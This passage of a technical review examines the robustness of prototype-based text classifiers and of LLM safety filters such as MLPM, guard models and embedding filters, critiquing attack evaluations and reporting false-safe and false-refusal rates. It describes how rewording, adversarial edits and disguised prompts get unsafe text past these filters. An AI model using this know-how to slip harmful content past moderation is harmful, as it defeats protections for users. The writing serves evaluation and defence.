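Averaging over all settings is a fairer check, and by this measure direct attacks still succeeded less often against prototypes in 44 of the 45 combinations and equally often in the other. The overall attack success rate was 59.6% against ordinary layers, 37.8% against the best prototypes and 47.6% against the average prototype classifier, so a little more than half of the advantage remained. For BERT under TextFooler, the averages were 82.1% on AG News, 51.3% on DBPedia and 92.4% on IMDB.

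A sensible developer would choose settings on one set of texts and attack the classifier on another, and would probably get a result between those in the two columns. The true benefit is likely to be worthwhile but smaller than the headline figures.

The advantage was much less reliable with transferred edits. Sourati and colleagues collected these by attacking three other models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and keeping the texts for which they had edits that fooled all three. For BAE on DBPedia, for example, 347 original entries gave 1,041 edited versions. The researchers then measured how many edited texts each classifier labelled correctly.

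With the best settings, prototypes were more accurate than the ordinary layer in 93.7% of conditions. Averaged over settings, they won in only 31.2%. There are at least two possible reasons why the average result is so much worse than for direct attacks:

- The attack success rate counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the edit, whereas accuracy on transferred edits counts every text. Settings that produce a poor classifier therefore reduce accuracy without necessarily raising the attack success rate.
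- Direct attacks rely on the classifier's scores. If the scores of prototype classifiers are harder to use, the attacks will fail more often even when label-changing edits exist. Transferred edits don't depend on those scores.

The data do not show which reason matters more. Transferred edits are also a much easier test than direct attacks. The ordinary BERT classifier labelled 85.9% of the transferred TextFooler reviews correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, 99.9% of attacks succeeded. An edit that crosses another model's boundary moves the embedding in a direction that is only loosely related to the tested model's boundary.

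Results were more encouraging on AdvGLUE, the collection of edited sentences that human evaluators filtered. Sourati and colleagues used 148 of its sentences, all short film comments labeled positive or negative. Prototypes raised accuracy from 29.8% to 50.4% with BART, from 42.0% to 51.1% with BERT and from 44.3% to 65.6% with Electra. All three models still gained accuracy when results were averaged over settings, but by less.

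But guessing at random between two labels gives about 50% accuracy. The ordinary classifiers scored lower because the collection consists of sentences selected for fooling similar models. Prototypes raised BART's and BERT's accuracy only to chance level, which a classifier could also reach by being less consistent. Electra's prototype version did clearly better than chance, but it was also much more accurate than the ordinary version on the unedited sentences (98.5% compared with 87.6%), so about half of its advantage may have nothing to do with the edits.

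Ordinary classifiers trained with added adversarial examples were more robust than the best prototype classifiers in 71.2% of conditions. This training was possible only because the researchers already had edited texts, which prototype classifiers don't need. Sourati and colleagues therefore recommend prototypes when efficiency matters most.

They also report that in every condition, at least one prototype classifier beat two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3. This is weak evidence of robustness, since GPT-4o labelled only 71.4% of the unedited AG News articles and 68.4% of the unedited DBPedia entries correctly. It made these errors because it had to follow category definitions that the smaller models had learned from thousands of examples.

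A test with paraphrases shows how much an attack's success depends on the search. When Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the texts, neither kind of classifier lost more than about two points of accuracy. A paraphrase can change far more words than TextFooler does, but nobody had selected these for their effect on the label. An attack that wrote many paraphrases of each text and kept the most damaging one would be a much harder test.

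### Why prototypes might help

In tests that changed one setting at a time, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance made no clear difference, and neither did the weights for keeping prototypes near real texts or far from one another. Robustness was poor with two prototypes and roughly stable from four to 64.

The design of the trained layer may partly explain why two prototypes do badly. The layer multiplies the distances by weights and adds the results, with no constant, so doubling both distances doubles every class's score and leaves the label unchanged. With two prototypes, the label therefore depends only on the ratio of the two distances, and the layer would have to separate all nine DBPedia categories using that one number. A strict nearest-prototype classifier doesn't have this limitation because it lacks the added layer, but it would need at least nine prototypes to recognize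 nine categories.

Training the classifier to cluster texts tightly around the prototypes also made attacks more successful. This training pulls only the original texts toward the prototypes and does not control where their edited versions go, so the extra room that tight clusters seem to leave between classes may not protect against edits. Sourati and colleagues suggest that tight clustering leaves too little variety in the embedding space. Their measurements do not clearly support this, because the spread of the transformed distances was about nine times larger with the stronger clustering.

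Their general explanation for the robustness of prototypes is that ordinary classifiers separate classes with hyperplanes, which are sensitive to noise, while prototypes measure similarity to the centre of a class. This can't be the whole explanation, because a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class and Euclidean distance also separates the classes with hyperplanes.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, offers another explanation, based on image classifiers. An ordinary layer scores a class by taking the dot product of the embedding and a weight vector. Wang shows that, in high-dimensional spaces, a small shift usually changes this score by a larger percentage than it changes a Euclidean distance. A classifier based on Euclidean distance also kept high accuracy under a small attack on CIFAR-10 that made an ordinary classifier's accuracy collapse.

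However, the percentage change in a score does not determine whether the label changes. Suppose that an embedding z and all the weight vectors have length one, and that z·w is 0.2 for one class. A shift of 0.1 toward w raises this score to 0.3, an increase of 50%. The Euclidean distance from z to w is 1.265, so the same shift can change it by at most 8%. But because all the weight vectors have the same length, the class with the highest dot product is always the class with the smallest distance. The two classifiers therefore give every embedding the same label, and any shift that fools one also fools the other. Wang's networks learned different embeddings for the two designs, which could account for much of the difference in robustness.

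Khan and colleagues separated these effects by fitting different classifiers to the same frozen image encoder. On MNIST, an attack that searches for the smallest label-changing edit needed an average distance of 1.57 against prototypes, compared with 0.91 against either a linear layer or a support vector machine. With one prototype per class, all three classifiers also had flat boundaries in the embedding space, so the prototypes' advantage must have come from where the boundaries lay or from how well the attack worked on each classifier.

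Sourati and colleagues ran no comparable experiment that isolates the nearest-prototype rule on text. They trained the last encoder layer separately for each design, so their results are weaker evidence about a classifier that averages a ready-made encoder's embeddings of a few examples. The five attacks were also general-purpose programs that could use the classifier's scores, but none searched specifically for words that would move a text from one prototype to another.

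### How evaluations can mislead

#### Edits that change the meaning

Invalid edits, which change a text's meaning, can make a classifier look less robust than it is, and they can be very common. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites Hou and colleagues (2023), who reported that 56.5% of their own attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

Sourati and colleagues checked their edits by comparing OpenAI embeddings of the original and edited texts. The average cosine similarity was 0.97, which they took as a sign that the meaning had hardly changed. But the measurements in the previous section showed that edits that reverse a sentence's meaning can leave the similarity just as high, so this figure does not establish that the two texts make the same claim. The filters in attacks such as TextFooler have the same weakness when they rely on sentence embeddings.

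Invalid edits can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In another DBPedia example, TextFooler changed "Diocese of Barra" to "Bishop of Barra" and "Diocese" to "Episcopal seat". The prototype classifier kept the label "place", which counts as withstanding the attack, although the entry's title now arguably names a person.

It is hard to predict how invalid edits affect a comparison between two classifiers. If half of the successful TextFooler edits against the ordinary BERT classifier on AG News were invalid, the attack would have found valid edits for about 44% of texts instead of 88.8%. An attack must change more words to fool a more robust classifier, which probably makes a larger share of its successful edits invalid. In that case, the published figures would understate the advantage of prototypes. Checking this requires people to read a sample of the edits for each classifier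 separately.

An attack whose filter accepts looser synonyms has more edits to choose from, so it will usually have a higher success rate, even if its search is worse. Two attacks' success rates are therefore comparable only if both attacks had to meet the same conditions.

#### Scores and gradients that hide the boundary

A classifier can seem robust because the attack gets no useful information from it. For example, the help desk could multiply its squared distances by 100 before turning them into probabilities. This would not change any labels. But the probability of billing for the original message would be 1.000 to three decimal places, and it would still be 1.000 after deleting "billed", "two" or "orders", so TextFooler could no longer use it to identify which word mattered. The attack's success rate would probably fall, although "you invoiced me for both shipments" would still be misclassified.

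The same thing happens with gradients. Wang built an image classifier that adjusts its prototypes according to the predictions of an ordinary layer. Those predictions jump from one class to another, so a tiny change to most images doesn't affect them, and the gradient doesn't show that a jump is near. Wang warns that standard attacks would make this classifier seem more robust than it is. Wang instead attacked several smoother substitute models, including the ordinary layer itself, and tested the resulting images on the real classifier.

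A tester could evaluate a text classifier similarly by attacking the raw distances instead of the reported probabilities, running a label-only attack that does not use the scores, and trying edits that fooled a similar classifier with an ordinary layer. If any of these succeeds where the standard attack failed, the first result overstated the classifier's robustness.

#### Attacking the wrong quantity

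A gradient-based attack searches for edits that increase a loss, which is a measure of the classifier's error. If the tester chooses a loss that includes a term irrelevant to changing the label, the attack becomes less effective. Khan and colleagues report making this mistake in their early experiments. They had trained their encoder with two losses, one for wrong labels and one for stretching distances too much, and they designed the attack to increase both. This made the classifier appear much more robust than it was.

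The error can be large enough to make an attack fail. Suppose the gradient of the classification loss has length 1 and points straight at the boundary, while the gradient of the extra loss has length 3 and is at a right angle to it. An attack that follows the sum of the two gets closer to the boundary by only 32% of the distance it moves. If it can move at most 0.1, it gets 0.032 closer and fails to reach a boundary 0.05 away, which an attack following the classification gradient alone would have crossed.

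Khan and colleagues corrected this by attacking only the part of the loss that affects the label, and warn other researchers about the problem. Their final comparison still used one loss for prototypes and another for the linear layers, so part of the difference between the classifiers may come from the attacks. They also ran their main multi-step attack from only one random starting point per image, and more would have given it more chances to succeed.

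Such problems are common enough that a new defence deserves some suspicion. Khan and colleagues cite a retest of 49 published image defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Measured robustness was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

A convincing test of prototype text classifiers would be run by an independent group that chooses the settings in advance, uses an attack aimed at the distances, and has people check the edits. It should also include a plain nearest-prototype classifier, with no trained layer above the distances, since many developers build that kind.

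## How prototype-based safety filters work and where their boundaries fall

A safety filter usually has only two classes, safe and unsafe. It can err by accepting an unsafe text, which may lead to someone being harmed, or by refusing a safe one, which leaves a user without help. The position of the boundary determines how often each error happens, and developers influence that position through their choice of encoder, example texts and threshold.

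The simplest design puts a separate sentence encoder in front of a chatbot and compares each prompt's embedding with either the means of the safe and unsafe classes or individual examples. In a nearest-neighbour filter, the closest few examples vote on the label. A new example of an attack counts in the vote for every text that has it among its nearest neighbours, whereas adding it to a mean of 1,000 others moves that mean only about a thousandth of the way towards it. A mislabelled example therefore also does more damage in a nearest-neighbour filter, although voting limits the damage.

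A separate encoder takes extra computing time, and similarity of meaning is only partly related to safety. Other filters use the vectors the chatbot already computes as it reads the prompt.

### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

The filter of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), takes this second approach. It checks a prompt before the language model starts to answer. Its embeddings are the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer gives to the prompt's tokens:

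1. Run each training prompt through the model once and save the hidden state of its last token at every layer. In these models, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt.
2. At each layer, average the states of the safe prompts and those of the harmful prompts. The two means are that layer's prototypes.
3. Estimate one covariance matrix for each layer, shared by both classes.
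4. For a new prompt, measure the Mahalanobis distance from its last-token state to both prototypes and turn the two distances into a probability of harm for that layer.
5. Multiply each layer's probability by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a final score between 0 and 1.

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so with only 1,000 training prompts the ordinary covariance estimate lacks the inverse that Mahalanobis distance requires. MLPM uses a regularized estimate, which adds a small amount of variance in every direction to make the matrix invertible.

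MLPM penalizes the total absolute size of the layer weights as it learns them. This sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the filter can skip those layers. A small subset of layers worked better than one layer or all of them. The most useful layers were in the middle of Mistral but near the end of OLMo 2.

The filter adds very little delay. With Llama 8B, checking one prompt took about 0.2 milliseconds, while processing a 1,024-token prompt took the model 118 milliseconds. An earlier version, in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, also used Mahalanobis distance but had no trained step.

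### A missing minus sign

Step 4 needs a formula that gives the closer prototype the higher probability. If d_s and d_h are the Mahalanobis distances to the safe and harmful prototypes, the standard form is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{e^{-d_h^2/2}}{e^{-d_h^2/2}+e^{-d_s^2/2}}.$$

If a prompt's squared distance is 7 to the harmful prototype and 9 to the safe one, its probability of harm is 0.73. Chrabąszcz and colleagues print the equation without a minus sign and with the distances themselves instead of half their squares. Their version gives 0.41 for the same prompt, so the filter would rate it as more likely safe than harmful even though it is closer to the harmful prototype.

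This is probably a misprint. For each class, their account of memory use lists a weight vector Σ⁻¹μ and a constant calculated from μ and Σ. Expanding the squared distance in the standard form gives the score

$$(\Sigma^{-1}\mu)\cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

for a hidden state h, after the term that both classes share cancels. A filter that uses the standard form therefore needs to store only that vector and a constant. With unsquared distances nothing would cancel, and the filter would need the whole inverse matrix.

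We can't tell from MLPM's good results which sign it used, because reversing the sign changes each layer's probability from p to 1 − p, and the training in step 5 could compensate by reversing the weights and adjusting a constant. Anyone who rebuilds the filter should use the standard form.

The printed formula for step 5 applies a sigmoid function to the weighted sum, with no constant term. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so if all the weights are positive, no prompt can score below 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag everything. A working version needs a constant term, some negative weights or a higher threshold.

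### How accurate the filter is

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight collections. With OLMo 2, it averaged an F1 of 90.18, compared with 88.93 for WildGuard, the best dedicated moderation model they tested. It scored below WildGuard with the other three main models, averaging 88.30 with Llama, 87.55 with Mistral and 85.95 with Qwen3. Nearly two thirds of MLPM's lead with OLMo 2 came from one collection, ToxicChat, where it scored 76.51 and WildGuard scored 70.14.

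F1 can make a poor filter look respectable. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where TP counts the harmful prompts that the filter flags, FP the safe prompts that it flags and FN the harmful prompts that it misses. Two of the eight collections contain no safe prompts, so a filter that flags everything scores 100 on both. From the sizes of all eight, such a filter would average 70.8. ShieldGemma, one of the dedicated models, averaged 73.10.

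The next table compares versions of MLPM, using average F1.

| Distance | Layers | Llama | Mistral | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

Switching to Mahalanobis distance brings most of the improvement. With that distance and the best single layer, the filter came within 0.9 points of the full version on every model. This slightly overstates the single layer's performance, because the researchers chose the layer using the test results. Still, a developer who accepts the loss of a few tenths of a point gets a filter with one flat boundary and can calculate the exact distance from any hidden state to it.

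Logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary directly to the labels, did worse than the two prototypes on three of the four models when both used only the last layer. On OLMo 2, logistic regression scored 86.82 and the prototypes scored 89.44. Asking the language models directly whether a prompt was safe worked even less well. On three models, ten wordings of the question averaged 72 to 75, and using the best wording for each collection raised the average to between 83 and 86.

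With 1,000 training examples, MLPM scored 84.0 to 87.1, above most of the dedicated models but below WildGuard. With 100 examples, it scored 79.2 to 85.7. It did not consistently outperform simpler methods at these training set sizes. On OLMo 2 with 1,000 examples, one of the two single-layer methods scored 87.19, slightly above MLPM's 87.07.

On seven collections of ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and exam questions, MLPM wrongly flagged about 1% of prompts with each of the four main models. This average includes some very easy cases. With Llama, the filter flagged no maths or programming prompts but 3.9% of general instructions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek, a reasoning model. With that version, the filter flagged 51% of the exam questions in MMLU, although its average F1 on the eight main collections was still 85.15.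 Developers therefore have to check false alarms separately for each language model and each kind of prompt.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the filter catches 85 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, so more than half of the 184 flagged prompts are harmless.

In a harder test on complete conversations, Chrabąszcz and colleagues had the model return a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt, then used WildGuard to judge the responses. Harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set still got harmful answers 14.6% to 18.3% of the time, down from 20.8% to 78.3% without the filter. Those prompts must have passed the filter, so its false-safe rate was at least about 15% to 18%. About 6% of the safe prompts got a refusal.

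### What the prototypes count as unsafe

The filter's errors are concentrated in certain subjects. Chrabąszcz and colleagues counted the WildGuardMix prompts that MLPM misclassified with all four language models. These made up 24% of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those about sexual content and 17% of those about fraud, but none of the prompts about violence or cyberattacks. One difficult prompt they cite asks a "robot babysitter" to plan a talk about sex and consent with a 15-year-old. People also disagree about such prompts, so some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels.

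MLPM's main version uses one mean per layer for all kinds of harm, and this average may also be a poor prototype for the milder ones. If most harmful examples are blatant, the mean lies close to them, and a subtly discriminatory request may be closer to ordinary conversation than to the mean. The Burma documents, with their two separate clusters, pose the same problem.

The boundary also depends on the training collection. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts with alarming words, MLPM on OLMo 2 scored 96.91 after training on WildGuardMix but only 76.21 after training on Aegis, another safety collection. On ToxicChat, training on ToxicChat's own examples raised the score from 76.51 to 83.35. Each collection has its own definition of harm, and the prototypes reflect that definition because they are averaged from the collection's examples.

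Much of what MLPM detects also depends on how the underlying language model was trained. With the same prototype method and training prompts, OLMo 2 scored 79.99 before it was trained to follow instructions and 90.18 afterwards. After only one billion tokens of training, it scored 50.13, which is worse than flagging everything. A developer who replaces the language model therefore has to build and test the filter again.

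### Why safe examples alone are not enough

MLPM needs examples of harmful prompts, which are unpleasant to collect and can never cover every kind of harm. An alternative is to use only safe examples and reject anything that doesn't resemble them. Kadadekar tested the simplest version of this idea, which averages the embeddings of safe responses and scores each new response by its cosine similarity to the mean. Zanbaghi and colleagues had proposed such a score for detecting sleeper agents, language models that behave badly only when a hidden trigger appears.

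Kadadekar proves that safe examples cannot show whether this score points the right way. Let μ_s and μ_u be the mean embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, all of length one. The average safe score minus the average unsafe score is

$$\|\mu_s\| - \frac{\mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|}.$$

The first term depends only on safe responses, while the second depends on μ_u. The formula does not guarantee that the difference is positive.

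For example, suppose the safe mean has length 0.8, so safe responses score 0.8 on average. If 80% of unsafe responses point exactly along the safe mean and 20% point the opposite way, unsafe responses average 0.6, which is lower than the safe average. If the split is 95% and 5%, they average 0.9, which is higher. The safe examples are identical in both cases, so no amount of safe data is enough to tell the two cases apart.

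The second case can arise because safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic. If the unsafe answers stick more closely to that topic, they can lie closer to the safe mean than many safe answers do.

The score z·(μ_s − μ_u) measures how far an embedding z lies along the line from the unsafe mean μ_u to the safe mean μ_s. Subtracting the unsafe mean ensures that safe texts score at least as high as unsafe ones on average, because the difference between the two average scores is ‖μ_s − μ_u‖², which can't be negative. The individual scores of the two groups may still overlap heavily.

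### What the audit found

Kadadekar compared these scores using ROC-AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. A ROC curve plots the share of safe responses that pass against the share of unsafe responses that pass, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. If three safe responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unsafe ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the safe response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means unsafe responses score higher more often than safe ones do.

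The table gives the AUC on three datasets. The ranges cover four encoders, two built for comparing sentences and two made from Qwen language models. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
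| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference between the means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled collections, similarity to the safe mean performed close to chance, scoring 0.457–0.545. Adding the unsafe mean raised scores to 0.588–0.738 with the same embeddings. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation also beat the safe mean in every comparison.

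Reversing the safe-mean score would have improved results on Aegis 2.0 but worsened them on BeaverTails. A developer could find out which direction was right only by looking at unsafe examples, which the method was supposed to avoid.

The trained linear classifier and the difference between the means both give flat boundaries, but the trained classifier did better, so the line between the means is not the best direction for separating these classes. Mahalanobis distance would change that direction, but Kadadekar did not test it.

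The comparisons on the human-labelled collections use safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. This control matters because dangerous questions get more unsafe answers. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection, a score based only on the prompt reached 0.741 to 0.831. On matched pairs it was exactly 0.5, because both responses have the same prompt. The Aegis comparison did not match responses by prompt, and a prompt-only score reached 0.621 to 0.649 there, so part of the high score for the difference between the means may come from the prompts.

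A filter that checks prompts, such as MLPM, can legitimately treat a dangerous topic as evidence that a prompt is harmful. This makes its task easier than judging responses to the same prompt, and may explain much of the difference between MLPM's results and Kadadekar's.

### Replacing the unsafe labels

Unlabelled responses can sometimes replace the unsafe examples. If a share π of a large unlabelled sample is unsafe, subtracting the sample's mean from the safe mean μ_s gives π(μ_s − μ_u), where μ_u is the unsafe mean. This vector has the same direction as μ_s − μ_u but is shorter. When Kadadekar used unlabelled samples that were 29% to 57% unsafe, the AUC was 0.563 to 0.710.

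With only 5% unsafe, it fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. The useful part of the difference was then only a twentieth of the distance between the class means. It was obscured by an unrelated difference between the safe responses in the two samples, which was 0.64 to 1.40 times that distance. Using 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses instead gave 0.571 to 0.791. Most chatbots probably receive few unsafe requests, so a small labelled set is likely to be more useful than a large sample of ordinary traffic.

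Kadadekar's proof covers similarity to a single mean, but other methods that use only safe examples work differently. Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy takes the hidden states of 200 safe prompts at one layer and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then measures the angle between each new prompt's hidden state and that direction, and flags angles that are unusual for safe prompts. If safe prompts average 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, it treats 45 and 75 degrees as equally suspicious. The accepted region is a band between two cones, so the filter can flag harmful prompts whether their angles are larger or smaller than usual. But it accepts any harmful prompt with an angle typical of safe prompts, and safe examples alone cannot show how common such prompts are.

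### What a threshold costs

A ranking becomes a filter only when someone chooses a threshold. With a safe prototype p and an unsafe prototype q, the filter accepts an embedding z if

$$z\cdot(p-q) \ge \tau.$$

The nearest-prototype rule with Euclidean distance sets τ to (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/2, which puts the boundary halfway between the prototypes. Raising τ moves the boundary toward the safe side without changing its angle. The filter then accepts fewer unsafe texts but also refuses more safe ones. An operating point is a threshold together with the error rates it produces.

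Kadadekar chose thresholds that let through at most 5% of the unsafe responses in a validation set, then applied them to new responses. The table shows the results for all-MiniLM-L6, as percentages.

| Collection | Score | Unsafe accepted | Safe accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Safe mean | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| BeaverTails | Difference between means | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe mean | 6.4 | 6.1 |
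| PKU-SafeRLHF | Difference between means | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Safe mean | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Difference between means | 5.3 | 24.5 |

A random score would accept equal shares of safe and unsafe responses. Adding the unsafe mean clearly helped on two collections, but the filter still refused most safe responses on all three. The highest share of safe responses it accepted with any encoder was 29.1%, on Aegis 2.0. Allowing 10% of unsafe responses through raised the share of safe responses accepted by all-MiniLM-L6 to 16%, 25% and 36% on the three collections. Kadadekar therefore recommends using these scores for diagnosis rather than filtering.

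An AUC well above 0.5 can still be of little practical use. In a simple model where safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.668, the result for all-MiniLM-L6 on PKU-SafeRLHF, means the two averages are only 0.61 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 5% of unsafe responses is then 1.64 standard deviations above the unsafe average and accepts about 15% of safe responses, close to the 17% that Kadadekar measured. Accepting 90% of safe responses at the same false-safe rate would require an AUC of about 0.98.

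The boundary in this example lies about one standard deviation beyond the average safe response, on the side away from the average unsafe response, so the filter rejects most safe responses. But an edit would have to move the average unsafe response more than five times as far to get it accepted as it would if the boundary were halfway between the averages.

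## How safety filters behave on edited and borderline text

Near its decision boundary, a safety filter can accept an unsafe text because an edit has moved the text's embedding to the safe side, or refuse a harmless text because it resembles unsafe ones.

For someone whose computer has frozen, "How do I end this process?" and "How do I kill this process?" mean the same thing. But "kill" also appears in many violent texts, so the second question may lie nearer to an unsafe prototype. To use invented numbers, suppose the first question's embedding is 0.50 from the safe prototype and 0.56 from the unsafe one, while the second's is 0.54 from the safe prototype and 0.53 from the unsafe one. Changing one word would then make the filter block a routine question.

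Testers measure how often a filter misses harmful text by editing texts it already catches and counting how many it then accepts. They measure wrongful refusals by collecting harmless prompts that look harmful and counting how many the filter refuses. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so a good result on one test means little without the result of the other.

### Fine-tuned guards before and after rewording

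In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how rewording affects six guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is safe. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts about hate speech from the ToxiGen collection. The same model then reworded each answer and discarded any version it judged to have a different meaning.

The guards scored each answer's safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counted as unsafe. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41, although both are polite refusals.

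The table shows the percentage of answers for which at least one rewording changed the label. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the answers by their original score: unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or safe (at least 0.75). The last column covers rewordings in unusual styles, such as legal language and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Safe, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
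| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 13.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 9.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 11.5 |

Label changes in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since those answers start near the boundary. The changes in the unsafe group are more worrying, because the guards had classified those answers with confidence and still changed between 36% and 75% of the labels.

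These percentages are closer to the risk from a user who keeps trying than to the chance that a single rewording changes the label. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of changing the label and every answer had ten rewordings, 65% of answers would change label at least once.

The unsafe group was probably also small, because rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% are typical of just a few answers, whereas a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500. The differences between guards in the first column may therefore be mostly due to chance.

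Some label changes may be corrections rather than errors, because Pinneri and Louizos compared each new label with the guard's own first label, which could have been wrong. The study therefore measures consistency and doesn't give a false-safe rate before and after rewording.

Some rewordings also changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos checked the Qwen judge against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for close similarity. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this share. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence, unlike the first, allows authorized people in.

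Unusual styles mostly caused guards to flag safe text as unsafe. Ordinary rewording changed fewer than 1% of the labels in the safe group, but unusual styles changed 6% to 49%. A guard that makes this error will refuse harmless requests from people who write in unusual ways.

The grouping by score can also mislead, because rescaling the scores changes which answers count as ambiguous. Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling, which makes a guard's scores more or less extreme, cut label changes in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. The rate fell only because the group contained different answers. Every text kept its label, since this scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

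### Embedding-based filters and disguised prompts

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built embedding-based filters. They used a ready-made sentence encoder to turn each prompt into 384 numbers, then trained seven small classifiers on these embeddings. None of the classifiers uses class means. The closest to a nearest-prototype classifier is a nearest-neighbour one, which keeps every training prompt and classifies a new prompt by the five nearest.

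At the default threshold, the nearest-neighbour classifier caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 94.7% for logistic regression and 95.9% for the best classifier. If its five neighbours have equal votes, it flags a prompt when at least two of them are harmful, so it missed 14% of harmful prompts even with a rule that favours flagging.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested the best classifier on three known families of disguised prompts. It caught all 60 samples of one family and all 100 of another, but none of the 60 in the third. A filter that misses 5% of such prompts would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty, so even a perfect result on 60 samples doesn't rule out a miss rate of that size.

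They report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught the whole third family without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But they chose the new threshold using those same 60 samples, and their figures conflict:

- They state that most of the 60 prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. A threshold of 0.03 would still miss those.
- If no harmless prompt scored above 0.03, there would be no false alarms at 0.25 either. Yet the classifier's reported precision at 0.25 implies about 124 among the 2,000.

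The low threshold therefore needs a new test on prompts that weren't used to choose it, including harmless prompts from other sources. All the harmful training prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so the classifier could have learned partly to recognize the collection. If so, false refusals would look rarer than they are, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts.

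These results don't show whether embedding-based filters are more or less stable than fine-tuned guards. Pinneri and Louizos tested only guards, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test both types on the same rewordings. Neither study measured the effect of typos. The encoders that Tao and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy when typos were frequent, so a filter built on such an encoder might well be fragile. This is an inference from similarity tests, not a measured error rate.

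### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers have tested both types on fixed collections of borderline prompts. The best known, XSTest, pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill a process", with unsafe counterparts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). A filter that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one prompt in such a pair wrong. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Testers calculate the false refusal rate from the safe ones alone (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026).

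Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran their prototype filter MLPM and several guards on 249 of the safe prompts and 197 of the unsafe ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives results for Arbiter, a fine-tuned guard that writes a short argument for each label before choosing one.

| Filter | Type | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| MLPM on Llama 8B | Prototypes | 97.44 |
| MLPM on OLMo 2 7B | Prototypes | 96.91 |
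| Arbiter | Fine-tuned guard | 95.57 |
| WildGuard | Fine-tuned guard | 95.26 |
| MLPM on Qwen3 8B | Prototypes | 92.23 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned guard | 88.52 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned guard | 85.59 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Fine-tuned guard | 82.41 |

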